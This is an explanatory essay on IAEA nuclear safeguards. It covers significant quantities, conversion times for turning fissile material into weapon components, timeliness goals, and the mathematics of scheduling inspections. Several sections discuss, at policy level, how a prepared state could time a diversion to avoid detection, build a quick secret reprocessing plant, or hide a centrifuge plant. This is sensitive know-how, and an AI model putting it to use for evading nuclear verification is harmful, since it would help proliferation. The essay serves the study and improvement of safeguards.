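# Detection timeliness, conversion times and breakout estimates in nuclear safeguards

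## What safeguards are meant to detect, and why time matters

Nuclear safeguards are the records, measurements and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. A state may lawfully own tonnes of this material for power stations and research reactors, but a state that has renounced nuclear weapons may not remove any of it to build a bomb. Inspectors can detect and report such a removal but have no power to stop it, so it matters a great deal whether they report it early enough for others to act.

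### The materials

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, whose nuclei split when a neutron strikes them and release more neutrons, which split further nuclei. In practice, the material is uranium-235 or plutonium. The official tables also list a third fissile material, uranium-233, but very little of it exists, as Shea and Chitumbo (1993) noted.

Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Nuclear power plants typically run on uranium enriched to about 4%, while weapons typically use about 90%. Uranium below 20% is called low enriched uranium (LEU), which specialists consider unsuitable for weapons, and uranium at 20% or above is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes two risks that a civilian enrichment plant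 therefore carries. The state could secretly make HEU in the plant itself, or it could take LEU away and enrich it further somewhere that inspectors never visit.

Reactors make plutonium out of uranium as they run. The plutonium leaves the reactor inside the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste products that make it hard to handle. A chemical treatment called reprocessing separates it. Some countries then blend the plutonium with uranium to make fresh reactor fuel, called mixed-oxide fuel. Blending gives little protection, because fresh fuel is not highly radioactive and Kuperman and colleagues judge the chemistry for extracting the plutonium again to be relatively straightforward.

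Safeguards rules divide nuclear material into two classes. Plutonium, uranium-233 and HEU are direct-use material, which can be used in a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation. LEU, natural uranium and thorium are indirect-use material, which must first be enriched or irradiated in a reactor.

### The treaty, the agency and paragraph 28

The legal basis for safeguards is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and agrees to accept safeguards to verify this. The IAEA, an international organization founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, does the verification. By mid-2025 it had safeguards agreements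 in force with 191 states. The IAEA reports that its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field during 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

The NPT requires a state without nuclear weapons to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, including material the state has failed to declare. The IAEA Safeguards Glossary (2022) derives three tasks from this: detecting the diversion of declared material, detecting undeclared production at declared plants, and detecting undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

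The model text for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 gives the objective of safeguards as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material, whether for nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown", and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. The IAEA explained in its *Bulletin* in 1980 that the words "for purposes unknown" free inspectors from having to show what a state wanted the missing material for.

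Neither paragraph 28 nor the rest of the document specifies how soon is timely or how much is significant. The figures came later from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group offered them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on those terms. In a booklet for general readers, the IAEA (1983) acknowledges that the figures cannot be deduced from "physical or technical axioms" and depend partly on policy. For "timely", the group used as a guide the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. For "significant", it used an estimate of how much material a first bomb takes.

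### How much is significant

That estimate is the significant quantity (SQ), which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount of material with which the making of a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The 2022 glossary gives these values:

| Material | Class | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Direct-use | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | Direct-use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
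| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) |
| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 tonnes |

The uranium figures cover only the uranium-235 in the material, so one SQ is about 28 kg of uranium metal enriched to 90%, or nearly two tonnes of uranium in reactor fuel enriched to 4%. The plutonium figure covers all the plutonium, whether from a military or civilian reactor. The only exception is plutonium made up largely of plutonium-238, which is used as a heat source.

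Because the uranium rows set different thresholds, enriching a stock further can increase the number of SQs it counts as. A stock of 375 kg of uranium at just under 20% enrichment contains 75 kg of uranium-235, which counts as one SQ. Cochran calculated that further enrichment would turn that stock into about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium, or about three SQs by the direct-use measure.

The glossary warns against confusing an SQ with a critical mass. A critical mass is the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction in a given arrangement, and it changes with the material's density and whatever surrounds it. An SQ is a planning figure based on the material a bomb-maker would have to acquire, including what is unavoidably lost in converting and machining it. In the 1983 booklet, the IAEA took its direct-use figures from a 1967 United Nations report and described the minimum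 critical mass for an explosion as smaller than those figures.

The dispute over how little material a weapon needs became public in August 1994, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that had long researched nuclear arms, asked the IAEA to cut its direct-use values about eightfold, to 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233 and 3 kg for uranium-235. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) gives the group's case. The plutonium bomb of 1945 used 6.1 kg, so the agency's figure of 8 kg is roughly the amount in that first design plus an allowance for scrap. The IAEA had acknowledged in 1983 that more sophisticated designs need less, but set them aside as "special cases that need not be considered here", arguing that only nuclear-weapon states had the techniques. Cochran and Paine replied that American designers already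 had those techniques by the early 1950s, that much of the relevant knowledge had since become public, and that safeguards apply to countries with very advanced industries as well as to beginners. They also thought it imprudent to add an allowance for scrap, since a state can recover much of it.

The replies that Cochran and Paine reprint do not really answer the technical point. An IAEA spokesman, David Kyd, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high, but that its member states set them. He said lower figures could easily double the cost of inspections, which was then $68 million a year. In the agency's formal reply, the head of its safeguards department wrote that repeated reviews had considered the physics, the spread of weapons technology and the cost, and had found too little reason for a change. The department head also made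 the fair point that inspectors have some chance of detecting the loss of any amount, including amounts below 8 kg.

Weapons experts outside the agency disagreed. Richard Garwin, a physicist and long-standing government adviser, wanted the plutonium figure lowered to 4 kg or less. Carson Mark, who had directed weapons design at Los Alamos, called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake", because it was far from clear that terrorists could manage with less material. But safeguards are meant to monitor states, not terrorists, and critics of the agency's figures seem to have been right about the physics. The agency kept its figures, which still appear in the 2022 glossary. An SQ is best understood as a rather generous planning unit that governments have agreed to use.

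The size of this unit also affects how soon inspectors would have to act. Cochran and Paine give a deliberately simplified example of a plant that makes plutonium fuel. Each year about 15 kg of plutonium sticks inside the equipment, and the operators can measure it only to within 10%, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. The uncertainty would take about five years to reach a threshold of 8 kg, but with a threshold of 1 kg, inspectors would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out within the first year.

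### Who takes the material, and how fast

Diversion, in the sense of paragraph 28, is an act by a state. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP 2022) defines it as using material committed to peaceful use for a purpose the agreement prohibits. The suspected state therefore owns the plant, keeps the records and receives the inspectors. It can falsify those records, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another site for the length of an inspection.

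Theft by insiders differs from diversion by a state, even when the same amount of material goes missing, because the state is the victim. It has guards, police and courts, and can pursue the thief and recover the material by force, while the IAEA has no such powers. A state also has reason to track amounts much smaller than a bomb requires, because plutonium is dangerous as a poison. Kuperman and colleagues treat both risks together, because good accounting should give warning of either. The times in the nuclear sections that follow are for states.

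A state can take the material in two ways. In an abrupt diversion, it removes a whole SQ in one action. The IAEA may also count a smaller removal as abrupt if it takes a large part of the declared stock. In a protracted diversion, the state removes many small amounts that add up to an SQ over one accounting period. If that period is a year, diverting 8 kg of plutonium means removing about 150 grams a week.

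Abrupt and protracted diversion call for different defences. Short detection times exist chiefly to counter abrupt diversion, where the state has all the material it needs on the first day. In protracted diversion, the state spends months collecting material, and the IAEA argued in 1983 that quick detection is unnecessary in that case. This holds only while the state is still collecting, because a state that processes each portion as it arrives could finish soon after removing the last one. Inspectors therefore have to detect the pattern before the total reaches an SQ.

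The agency also thought abrupt diversion was the less likely of the two, because the next stocktaking would reveal it and a state could instead leave the NPT lawfully on three months' notice. But it expected more countries to become capable of abrupt diversion as reprocessing and enrichment spread.

### The comparison of times

The wish for warning is older than the IAEA. American planners in 1946 already wanted a system that would give "early, unambiguous and reliable signals" of a nation's steps towards atomic warfare. The modern term is timely warning: detection early enough for others to confirm the breach, decide what to do and act before the weapon exists. As a condition on times it reads:

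$$t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{confirmation}} + t_{\text{response}} < t_{\text{violator}}$$

Detection time runs from the removal of the material to the first sign that something is wrong. Confirmation is the time needed to rule out innocent causes, such as a measuring error or a misprinted form, and to establish the finding well enough to report it. Response is the time it takes for other governments to agree on a measure and for the measure to take effect. The right-hand side covers everything the violator still has to do between taking the material and having a weapon.

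Paragraph 28 covers only detection. A detection-time target equal to the time the violator needs would satisfy its wording but leave no time for the other two terms. Cochran objected to this, finding that the agency's targets for direct-use material left too little time even for its staff to write a report and its Board of Governors to refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council, let alone for diplomacy to work.

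Late detection still has some value, because a government that expects to be punished afterwards may never start diverting material. Paragraph 28 also makes deterrence an aim of safeguards. But deterrence depends on how the state expects others to respond, which the IAEA admitted it could not know.

Suppose a state needs 60 days to turn removed material into a finished weapon, and inspectors visit its store every 30 days. If the state empties the store just after a visit, detection takes the full 30 days. Inspectors then need 14 days to confirm and report the loss, and governments need another 21 to respond, for a total of 65 days. The response comes five days after the weapon is finished, even though inspectors noticed the loss with 30 days left.

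Visits every 15 days would cut the total to 50 days and leave a margin of ten days. But if the same state prepared better and needed only 30 days, the response would come too late even if an alarm sounded at the moment of removal, because confirmation and response together take 35 days. More frequent inspections could not fix this. Other governments would have to confirm and respond faster, or the state would have to start with more work left to do, for instance with less material in the store.

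## How long it takes to turn material into weapon components

The time a violator needs depends heavily on the material it has taken. Plutonium metal needs little further work, while natural uranium needs a great deal. The IAEA defines conversion time as the time a state would need to turn a given form of nuclear material into the finished metal components of a nuclear explosive, if it had completed all its other preparations. The middle column of the table below gives the work that remains, and the right-hand column gives the four conversion time ranges from the IAEA's 2022 glossary.

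| Material at the start | Work still to do | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 as metal | Shaping | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as pure compounds, in fresh mixed-oxide fuel and other unirradiated mixtures, or in scrap | Separation or purification where necessary, conversion to metal, shaping | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | Reprocessing, conversion to metal, shaping | 1–3 months |
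| LEU, natural or depleted uranium, thorium | Enrichment, or irradiation and reprocessing; then conversion to metal, shaping | 3–12 months |

### What the work involves

A state that takes metal only has to cast and machine it. Fuel plants mostly handle oxides and other compounds, which the state must first convert to metal. It must also separate the plutonium from the uranium in fresh mixed-oxide fuel, and purify any scrap. According to the glossary, no single factor determines the range of one to three weeks, but pure compounds tend towards the short end and mixtures and scrap towards the long end.

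Workers must reprocess irradiated fuel by remote control behind heavy shielding before they can convert and shape the plutonium. Cochran reports that operators let fuel from power reactors cool for 180 days or more before reprocessing, because of its radioactivity and heat, but can reprocess fuel sooner if it has spent less time in a reactor. The range of one to three months therefore seems to fit fuel that has already cooled in a storage pond for some time, since the usual wait for fuel straight out of a power reactor would alone take longer than that.

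Indirect-use material needs the most work. Thorium, for instance, must be irradiated in a reactor to make uranium-233, which the state must then separate by reprocessing. The range is wide partly because it covers everything from natural uranium to uranium enriched to just under 20%, and uranium that starts out more enriched needs less work. Cochran's figures imply that a centrifuge plant with a capacity of roughly one SQ of HEU a year would take about 13 months starting from natural uranium, but only two to four months starting from reactor fuel enriched to 4%, depending on how much uranium-235 the operators were willing to leave in the waste.

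### A well-prepared violator

The ranges are this short because the IAEA assumes that the state already has every plant it needs for conversion and manufacture, has tested its processes (for instance by making dummy components out of a substitute material), and has made, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA added that the diversion would be one step in a planned sequence, which the state had chosen to finish at least one device with little risk of discovery. The 2022 edition drops that sentence from the definition but keeps the same ranges.

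Few states can fit this description, but inspectors cannot reliably tell which ones do, because they count material at declared sites and a workshop for shaping metal could be anywhere. The agency's standard inspection rules therefore assume that any state could have the necessary capability. NTI (2020), an American nuclear security non-profit, gives the same reasoning in its history of safeguards, noting that a state may have plants outside safeguards where it can process diverted material.

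Iraq is the best-known reason to take secret weapon preparations seriously. It belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspections before the 1991 Gulf War had found nothing wrong. After the war, as NTI recounts, the IAEA found that Iraq had secretly worked on enrichment, experimented with reprocessing and developed a weapon design. This is good evidence that a state can make preparations without inspectors noticing, but weaker evidence that any state has ever been as ready as the IAEA assumes, with finished plants and a tested device lacking only its nuclear core.

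The IAEA's conversion time also excludes moving the diverted material to the conversion plant, assembling the device and any later steps. These need not take long, but they matter when conversion itself may take only days. In 1945, according to Cochran, uranium shipments from the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, typically took two days by road and rail. Two days would add at least a fifth to a conversion time of seven to ten days.

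The figures are therefore far too short for a beginner. A state that seized 8 kg of plutonium metal tomorrow with no workshop, practice or design would not have weapon components in ten days. It would first have to build the workshop, learn to use it and develop the rest of the device. The time needed for that last task, called the weaponization time, is estimated separately and is much disputed. So the table is a poor guide to how long a typical country would take, and is closer to an estimate of how little time inspectors might have if the state were already well prepared.

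The IAEA's conversion times can overstate how long a state would need to turn material into weapon components. The IAEA sets them by the form of the material, not by the state's capabilities, so spent fuel has the same conversion time of one to three months in a country with a large reprocessing industry as in a country with a single reactor. The size of the SQ is also disputed, and Cochran points out that a large cut in the SQ values could significantly change the conversion times, since the state would have less material to reprocess or enrich.

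### Where the figures came from

The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation supplied both the SQ values and the conversion times. Cochran, drawing on work by the physicist Marvin Miller, says the group spent several years on the problem. It identified four ideas in paragraph 28 that needed numerical values: how much material is significant, how soon a diversion must be detected, how probable detection must be, and how often inspectors may raise a false alarm. The agency presented the resulting goals to its Board of Governors in its safeguards report for 1977.

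In its 1983 booklet, the IAEA defined conversion time as the time required "under optimal conditions" and called its figures "obviously rough approximations". The booklet gives seven to ten days for metal and one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, as the glossaries do. For natural uranium and LEU, however, it gives "about one year", while the 2001 glossary gives three to twelve months. The agency therefore seems to have accepted by 2001 that a state could get from LEU to a weapon component in as little as a quarter of the time it had first published. The figures have not changed since then.

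It is hard to say how much analysis lay behind the original numbers, but an American document from the same months suggests there may have been little. In *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles*, Shea and Smith (1978) reported to the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on a cable that the State Department had sent to its embassies in October 1977. The cable proposed that the IAEA should be able to detect the loss of a weapon's worth of plutonium or more highly enriched uranium within one week, or within two to three months if the material was in irradiated fuel. Its drafters based these periods directly on the time a state would need to put the material to use. According to Shea and Smith, nobody had done a formal study to derive the proposed criteria or rigorously checked that they were consistent with each other.

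American officials had wanted the cable ready for the advisory group's September meeting, but it went out too late, so it is not evidence of how the group reached its own values. It does show the kind of argument surrounding them. The drafters held that the goals should follow from the danger, and that the agency should not lower them merely because it could not yet meet them. The NRC's staff replied that a goal should be achievable by some foreseeable means within a reasonable time, and doubted that inspectors could detect anything within a week under the existing agreements. The figures were partly a matter of policy, because whether to plan for a fully prepared state or an average one is a choice about how much risk and how much inspection governments will accept.

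### The evidence from 1945

Cochran tested the figure for metal against the bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The test is reasonable because the Americans were in roughly the position the IAEA assumes. They had already assembled and tested the bomb's non-nuclear parts, and Los Alamos was waiting for the last of the uranium from Oak Ridge.

Cochran infers the conversion time from production and shipping dates. Oak Ridge sent its HEU to Los Alamos in small batches over about a year. He estimates that Oak Ridge had produced about 67 kg by 14 July 1945, only 3 kg more than the bomb contained. Since some material is always lost in working, it had probably not produced enough before that date. The last batch would have reached Los Alamos on 16 July, after two days' travel. The last finished components flew out of Albuquerque on the morning of 26 July for the Pacific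 island of Tinian. That leaves nine days to turn the last batch into components, or fewer if it left Oak Ridge later than Cochran supposes.

Nine days falls within the range of seven to ten, but Cochran inferred the figure from production estimates, not a workshop log, and a small error in his total for mid-July would shift it by several days. Los Alamos had also received most of the uranium earlier and spent those nine days on the last few components, so the episode does not show that anyone shaped a whole SQ of metal in that time. Cochran replies that the Hiroshima design used far more than 25 kg of uranium and many separate parts, whereas a design that works with one SQ would need only one or two parts. A state today would probably also benefit from eighty years of improvements in machine tools, though perhaps not from staff as skilled as those at Los Alamos in 1945. On balance, the evidence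 supports the IAEA's range as the right order of magnitude for uranium, but it has no direct bearing on plutonium metal.

The wartime plutonium programme offers a check on the figure for irradiated fuel. At Hanford in Washington State, the Americans let the first fuel from their plutonium-producing reactors cool for only 32 to 50 days, and had plutonium within a week of starting to process a batch. Adding the IAEA's one to three weeks for turning a compound into finished components gives a total of six and a half to eleven weeks, again within the official range. But this fuel had spent relatively little time in a reactor, and the Americans had built the processing plants for the purpose.

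### A reprocessing plant in a hurry

Most states have no reprocessing plant and would have to build one to separate plutonium from spent fuel. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory memorandum of 30 August 1977, written while the advisory group was working on its figures, described a small, simple plant for reprocessing spent fuel from power reactors. According to Cochran, the memorandum concluded that such a plant could be running four to six months after construction began and could produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal, somewhat more than one SQ, about a week later. A later study at Sandia Laboratories estimated that a very small staff would need about eight months for the preparations.

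The memorandum caused some alarm in Washington, and the audit office of the US Congress, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), asked government agencies about it. GAO's *Quick and Secret Construction of Plutonium Reprocessing Plants* (1978) reports that opinions differed widely. Many countries without nuclear weapons had, or could acquire, the ability to build such a plant given unlimited time. The auditors judged building one in four to six months "not highly probable" but credible under some circumstances. The agencies they consulted believed that a state would run a substantial risk of discovery while building and operating the plant. However, GAO had only limited access to information on that point and observed that the means of detection had gaps.

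At first sight four to six months contradicts the IAEA's one to three. In fact the two estimates start from different moments. The Oak Ridge period begins when construction does, and conversion time begins when the fuel goes missing. Suppose that three states each remove one SQ of plutonium in spent fuel that has already cooled:

- One has no reprocessing plant and starts building on the day of the removal. Even on the Oak Ridge schedule, with a week to produce metal and another seven to ten days for shaping, it would need roughly four and a half to six and a half months.
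- Another finished a secret plant last year. This is the state that the IAEA has in mind, and the official estimate is one to three months.
- The last has an openly declared reprocessing plant, and could leave the spent fuel alone and take plutonium that the plant has already separated. Its conversion time would then be one to three weeks.

A patient government would build the facilities it needed before diverting any fuel. During the months of construction, inspectors counting the fuel assemblies in the ponds would find none missing, so any warning would have to come from another source, such as intelligence about the building site.

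If a finished plant could produce more than one SQ of plutonium metal in its first week, as the Oak Ridge figures suggest, a state with such a plant could have components in under three weeks. Even the lower end of the IAEA's range for irradiated fuel, which is one to three months, would then be too long. But the Oak Ridge figures come from a conceptual design, and a new plant handling intensely radioactive fuel would probably not work as intended in its first week. The IAEA's range allows for some delays. Still, this is where a well-prepared state could most easily beat the official estimate, and Cochran, though severe about much else, does not challenge that estimate.

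### Cochran's objections

Cochran, a harsh critic of the agency, accepts much of its conversion-time table. He considers seven to ten days adequate for metal and one to three months adequate for irradiated fuel, so long as the state has no reprocessing plant. He also accepts the lower ends of the other two ranges, but he calls the upper ends too generous (three weeks for compounds and mixtures, twelve months for LEU).

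Cochran argues that chemists have long known how to turn plutonium compounds into metal, and that a small shielded facility could process a few SQs in a matter of days. If shaping takes another seven to ten days, the total should be about two weeks at most. This is persuasive for pure compounds, but the IAEA's note to the table already places those near the short end of the range. The long end is for mixtures and scrap, which need extra chemical work and which his example does not cover. He and the IAEA therefore disagree by perhaps a week, over mixtures and scrap.

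Cochran's case on LEU is stronger. A state with a declared enrichment plant could rearrange it to produce HEU, and a state with a small hidden plant could feed it diverted LEU. Cochran thinks hiding a plant would be fairly easy. He quotes Miller's estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make an SQ of HEU a year would occupy about 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts. He concludes that a state with either kind of plant could convert LEU in weeks to months, depending on the plant's size and technology. If so, the one-year estimate fits a state starting from natural uranium with little enrichment capacity, but would be misleading for a state with a stock of 4% enriched fuel and many centrifuges.

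Cochran's most consequential objection is that where a state has a declared reprocessing plant, even a pilot plant, the agency should use the conversion time for separated compounds, one to three weeks, instead of the time for irradiated fuel. He argues that such a state could remove separated plutonium without being caught, because no plant can measure its plutonium perfectly. He calculates that ordinary measurement error would hide the loss of one SQ in about a month at a large plant and in about a year at a pilot plant. He gives Japan as an example of a country with such a plant, but does not suggest that it has diverted anything. Some newer reprocessing methods would leave the plutonium mixed with other radioactive elements, which is supposed to make it harder to misuse. Cochran grants that this might hinder a thief on the staff, but expects it to delay a state with a small shielded facility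 by only a few days.

The IAEA's table already covers plutonium that has left the reprocessing line, which the agency classes as a compound with a conversion time of one to three weeks. This applies to the plutonium in the plant's store, but it does not address Cochran's point about the country as a whole. He argues that once a state is legally operating a reprocessing plant, the radioactivity of its spent fuel no longer gives inspectors any extra time, because the plant can remove it.

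The agency presents its figures as approximate, which answers part of this criticism. It labels the ranges "order of days", "order of weeks" and "order of months", and showing that three weeks should be two does not refute an estimate that may be wrong by half. But rough figures can still do harm if someone plans around the longer times, so Cochran wanted the agency to work from the lower end of each range. Approximation also does not excuse putting a country in the wrong range, because the difference between one week and three months is much larger than any rounding.

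The IAEA's more recent planning considers the state, to some extent, as well as the material. The 2022 glossary describes acquisition path analysis, in which analysts set out the sequences of steps by which a particular country could obtain one SQ of weapons-usable metal. One of its examples begins with diverted spent fuel, continues with undeclared reprocessing at a declared plant and ends with conversion to metal at a hidden site. Unlike the four ranges in the table, this analysis can account for a reprocessing plant that a country already has.

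## How conversion times become inspection schedules

The IAEA plans its inspections around timeliness goals, which are target detection times for each category of material. For the abrupt diversion of one SQ, the IAEA's 2001 glossary gives a goal of one month for unirradiated direct-use material (such as separated plutonium or fresh HEU fuel), three months for direct-use material in irradiated fuel, and one year for indirect-use material. These goals determine how often inspectors must visit a site between its annual stocktakings.

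Compared with the conversion times, the goals look slow:

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Goal as a multiple of conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | 3 to 4.3 |
| The same materials as compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 1.4 to 4.3 |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | 1 to 3 |
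| LEU, natural or depleted uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year | 1 to 4 |

By the agency's estimates, a well-prepared state that took plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish weapon components about three weeks before the next one.

### How ten days became a month

The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, which supplied the conversion times, advised a detection time "of the same order of magnitude" as the conversion time, not necessarily within it. The IAEA explained in a footnote to its 1983 booklet that this meant a factor of one to three. A one-month goal for metal just fits the advice if conversion takes ten days, the slow end of the range. If a state needed only seven days, the goal would have to be three weeks at most.

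The one-year goal for indirect-use material now departs from the advice in a similar way. It matched the agency's original estimate of the conversion time, but the agency kept the goal at one year when it cut the lower end of that estimate to three months.

The inspection goal for plutonium and HEU used to be stricter. The 1983 booklet describes goals of two to three weeks, which the agency called the upper end of the range its advisers had recommended. By 2001 the published goal was one month.

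The agency had a practical reason for not simply adopting the conversion time. The most thorough way to check whether a plant has lost material is a physical inventory, for which the operator stops the process, cleans out the equipment and, ideally, converts everything inside into a form that can be measured accurately. This often takes more than seven to ten days, so a plant that had to complete an inventory at that interval would never produce anything. The agency put the practical limit at four shutdowns a year and observed that most operators would be reluctant to accept more than one or two. Inventories alone can therefore detect a loss within three months at best, and more often within six months or a year.

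So the timeliness goals are a compromise between the danger and what inspectors and operators can bear. The agency acknowledged this in 1983, writing that timeliness must be "achievable with reasonable effort". *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reported that specialists held a wide range of views on what timely detection meant, how much was needed, and whether extra effort should go into detecting losses sooner or detecting smaller ones.

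### What inspectors do between inventories

To meet goals shorter than a year, the agency makes interim inspections. Inspectors check that no one has removed a large amount of material since the last visit, but they don't stop the plant to count everything again. Their methods depend on whether the material moves.

Spent fuel in a storage pond is rarely moved. In the early 1980s the agency watched ponds with pairs of tamper-proof film cameras that took pictures at short intervals. By developing and reviewing the film every two to three months, an inspector could spot an unreported removal within the timeliness goal for irradiated fuel. Inspectors also put seals on containers and stores, and if a seal is intact they don't have to measure the contents again. In plants where plutonium or HEU flows through the equipment, they rely on frequent partial inventories, although measurement error limits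 how much these can reveal. At some larger plants the agency keeps inspectors on site continuously.

Even a simple store takes some effort to check. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, describe a store for 130 heavy casks of spent fuel beside the Emsland nuclear power plant at Lingen in northern Germany. They assume that a cask holds 19 fuel assemblies with about 5 kg of plutonium in each, so a single cask contains nearly twelve SQs, and a state would need to break only one seal to reach them. Inspectors take an inventory once a year and make a routine inspection every three months, mainly to check seals. Checking a seal takes about five minutes, and a one-day visit may leave two to three hours for this, enough for 24 to 36 seals. In a store of 120 casks, the chance that a visit covers one particular broken seal is therefore 20 to 30%. Cameras improve the chance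 of detection, and newer electronic seals can be read from outside the hall, which also spares inspectors the radiation. The agency's planning allows for probabilities as low as 20%. Its 2001 glossary lists two detection probabilities for planning samples, 90% for "high" and 20% for "low".

The agency also makes some visits at short notice or unannounced, so that the state cannot use a published timetable to work out when it will next be safe to divert material.

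### The odds of catching a diversion in time

If a state needs ten days to turn stolen metal into components, inspectors can detect the loss in time by visiting at least once during those ten days. This assumes, generously, that every inspection would detect it.

If inspectors visit every 30 days on a fixed timetable and the state removes the metal on a day chosen without regard to it, the chance of a visit within the next ten days is one in three. But a state that has prepared a secret workshop will probably plan around the timetable too. If it removes the metal just after a visit, the inspectors will not return for almost 30 days, which is too late to detect the removal in time.

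Now suppose that visits come at random, still averaging one every 30 days, with the same small chance of a visit on any day whatever happened the day before. For a conversion time $c$ and an average gap $T$ between visits, the chance of at least one visit in time is

$$P = 1 - e^{-c/T} = 1 - e^{-10/30} \approx 28\%.$$

This 28% chance is slightly worse than one in three because random visits sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps. However, it is the same for every starting day, including the day after a visit. Compared with regular visits, random timing therefore lowers the chance of detection by about five percentage points if the state ignores the schedule, but raises it by 28 points if the state starts just after a visit.

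Neither figure is high. Reaching 90% with purely random visits would require an average gap of $10/\ln 10$, or about 4.3 days, between visits. That is about 84 visits a year to one site. In 2024 the IAEA averaged between two and three verification activities per site.

Inspectors can do better by making every tenth day a possible inspection day and drawing lots each time to decide whether to go. Any ten-day period contains one such day, so if they go on a third of them, they have a one-in-three chance of catching any diversion, and the state can't predict the next draw from past visits. If they go on nine in ten, they reach 90% with about 33 visits a year instead of 84, and if they go every time, they catch every diversion with 37. Random timing is therefore mainly useful when inspectors can't visit as often as the conversion time requires, since a fixed timetable works well once they can.

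These figures overstate how well the inspections work in two ways. They count a diversion as caught even if the visit falls on the tenth day, when the components are nearly finished and no time remains to respond. They also assume that a visit during the diversion always finds the loss. If a visit finds it only one time in five, as with the smaller samples of seals at a store like Lingen's, random monthly visits would catch the ten-day diversion only about 6% of the time.

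### What the best schedule looks like

The inspectors' choice of days depends on the state's, and vice versa, so mathematicians treat the problem as a game between two players with opposed interests. Much of this work is about minimizing the average delay between a violation and its detection, without setting a deadline. In *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982), Diamond looked for the random timetable that minimizes the inspector's expected loss when the violator makes the choice that is worst for the inspector.

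Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, restate Diamond's solution for a single inspection during the year, followed by a perfect one at the end. It is easy to see that no fixed date can be part of a stable solution. If the inspector always came on 1 July, the violator would start on 2 July and enjoy half a year undisturbed, and the inspector would then want to come on 3 July, and so on. The inspector should instead draw the date at random, with the probability density

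$$h(s) = \frac{1}{1-s}, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1 - \frac{1}{e},$$

where $s$ is the fraction of the year that has passed. The later dates in this range are the more likely ones, but the inspector never comes after about day 231, because by then the final inspection is near enough. Whenever the violator starts within this range, the expected delay before detection is $1/e$ of a year, or about 134 days. An inspection on a known date in mid-year allows a delay of about 183 days, so the surprise saves seven weeks.

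It is doubtful whether nuclear inspectors can achieve this saving, because Diamond's result requires that the violator does not notice the inspection. This may be realistic in Rothenstein and Zamir's example of a factory polluting a river, where officials can take a sample unseen. In a nuclear plant, however, someone has to let the inspectors in. Avenhaus and Krieger also analyse an operator who watches for the inspection and can wait until it is over. With one perfect inspection a year, the inspector then cannot reduce the expected delay below half a year, which a fixed date also achieves. The operator can start the violation either on the first day or immediately after the visit. Moving the visit earlier shortens the delay if the operator starts on the first day, but lengthens it by the same amount if the operator waits.

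Inspections that can miss a violation lengthen the expected delay a great deal. If there are no false alarms and the surprise inspection misses a violation with probability $\beta$, Rothenstein and Zamir's formula for the expected delay reduces to $e^{-(1-\beta)}$ of a year. If the inspection finds the loss one time in five, the expected delay is about 299 days, most of the way to the final stocktaking. False alarms seem to matter less. Avenhaus and Canty had earlier modelled a series of inspections with both kinds of error. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, that work shows that the best inspection dates and expected delays depend only weakly on the false-alarm rate.

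The best timetable also depends on the inspector's aim. Avenhaus and Krieger compare two aims for a store where inspectors may make one surprise visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. If only detection within one quarter of a diversion counts as success, they should choose each date with a probability of 1/3, and they succeed one time in three. If they want to minimise the average delay, they should choose the dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The average delay is then 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months.

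A strict deadline fits the idea of conversion time more naturally than an average delay does. Avenhaus and Krieger build most of their analysis on the average delay because governments may take weeks or months to react to a detected diversion, much longer than the conversion time. If the response will be late anyway, earlier detection is still better, but little changes at the moment the conversion time runs out. This is a sensible objection to treating the conversion time as a strict deadline, but accepting it means conceding that inspections at realistic intervals often cannot give timely warning for direct-use material.

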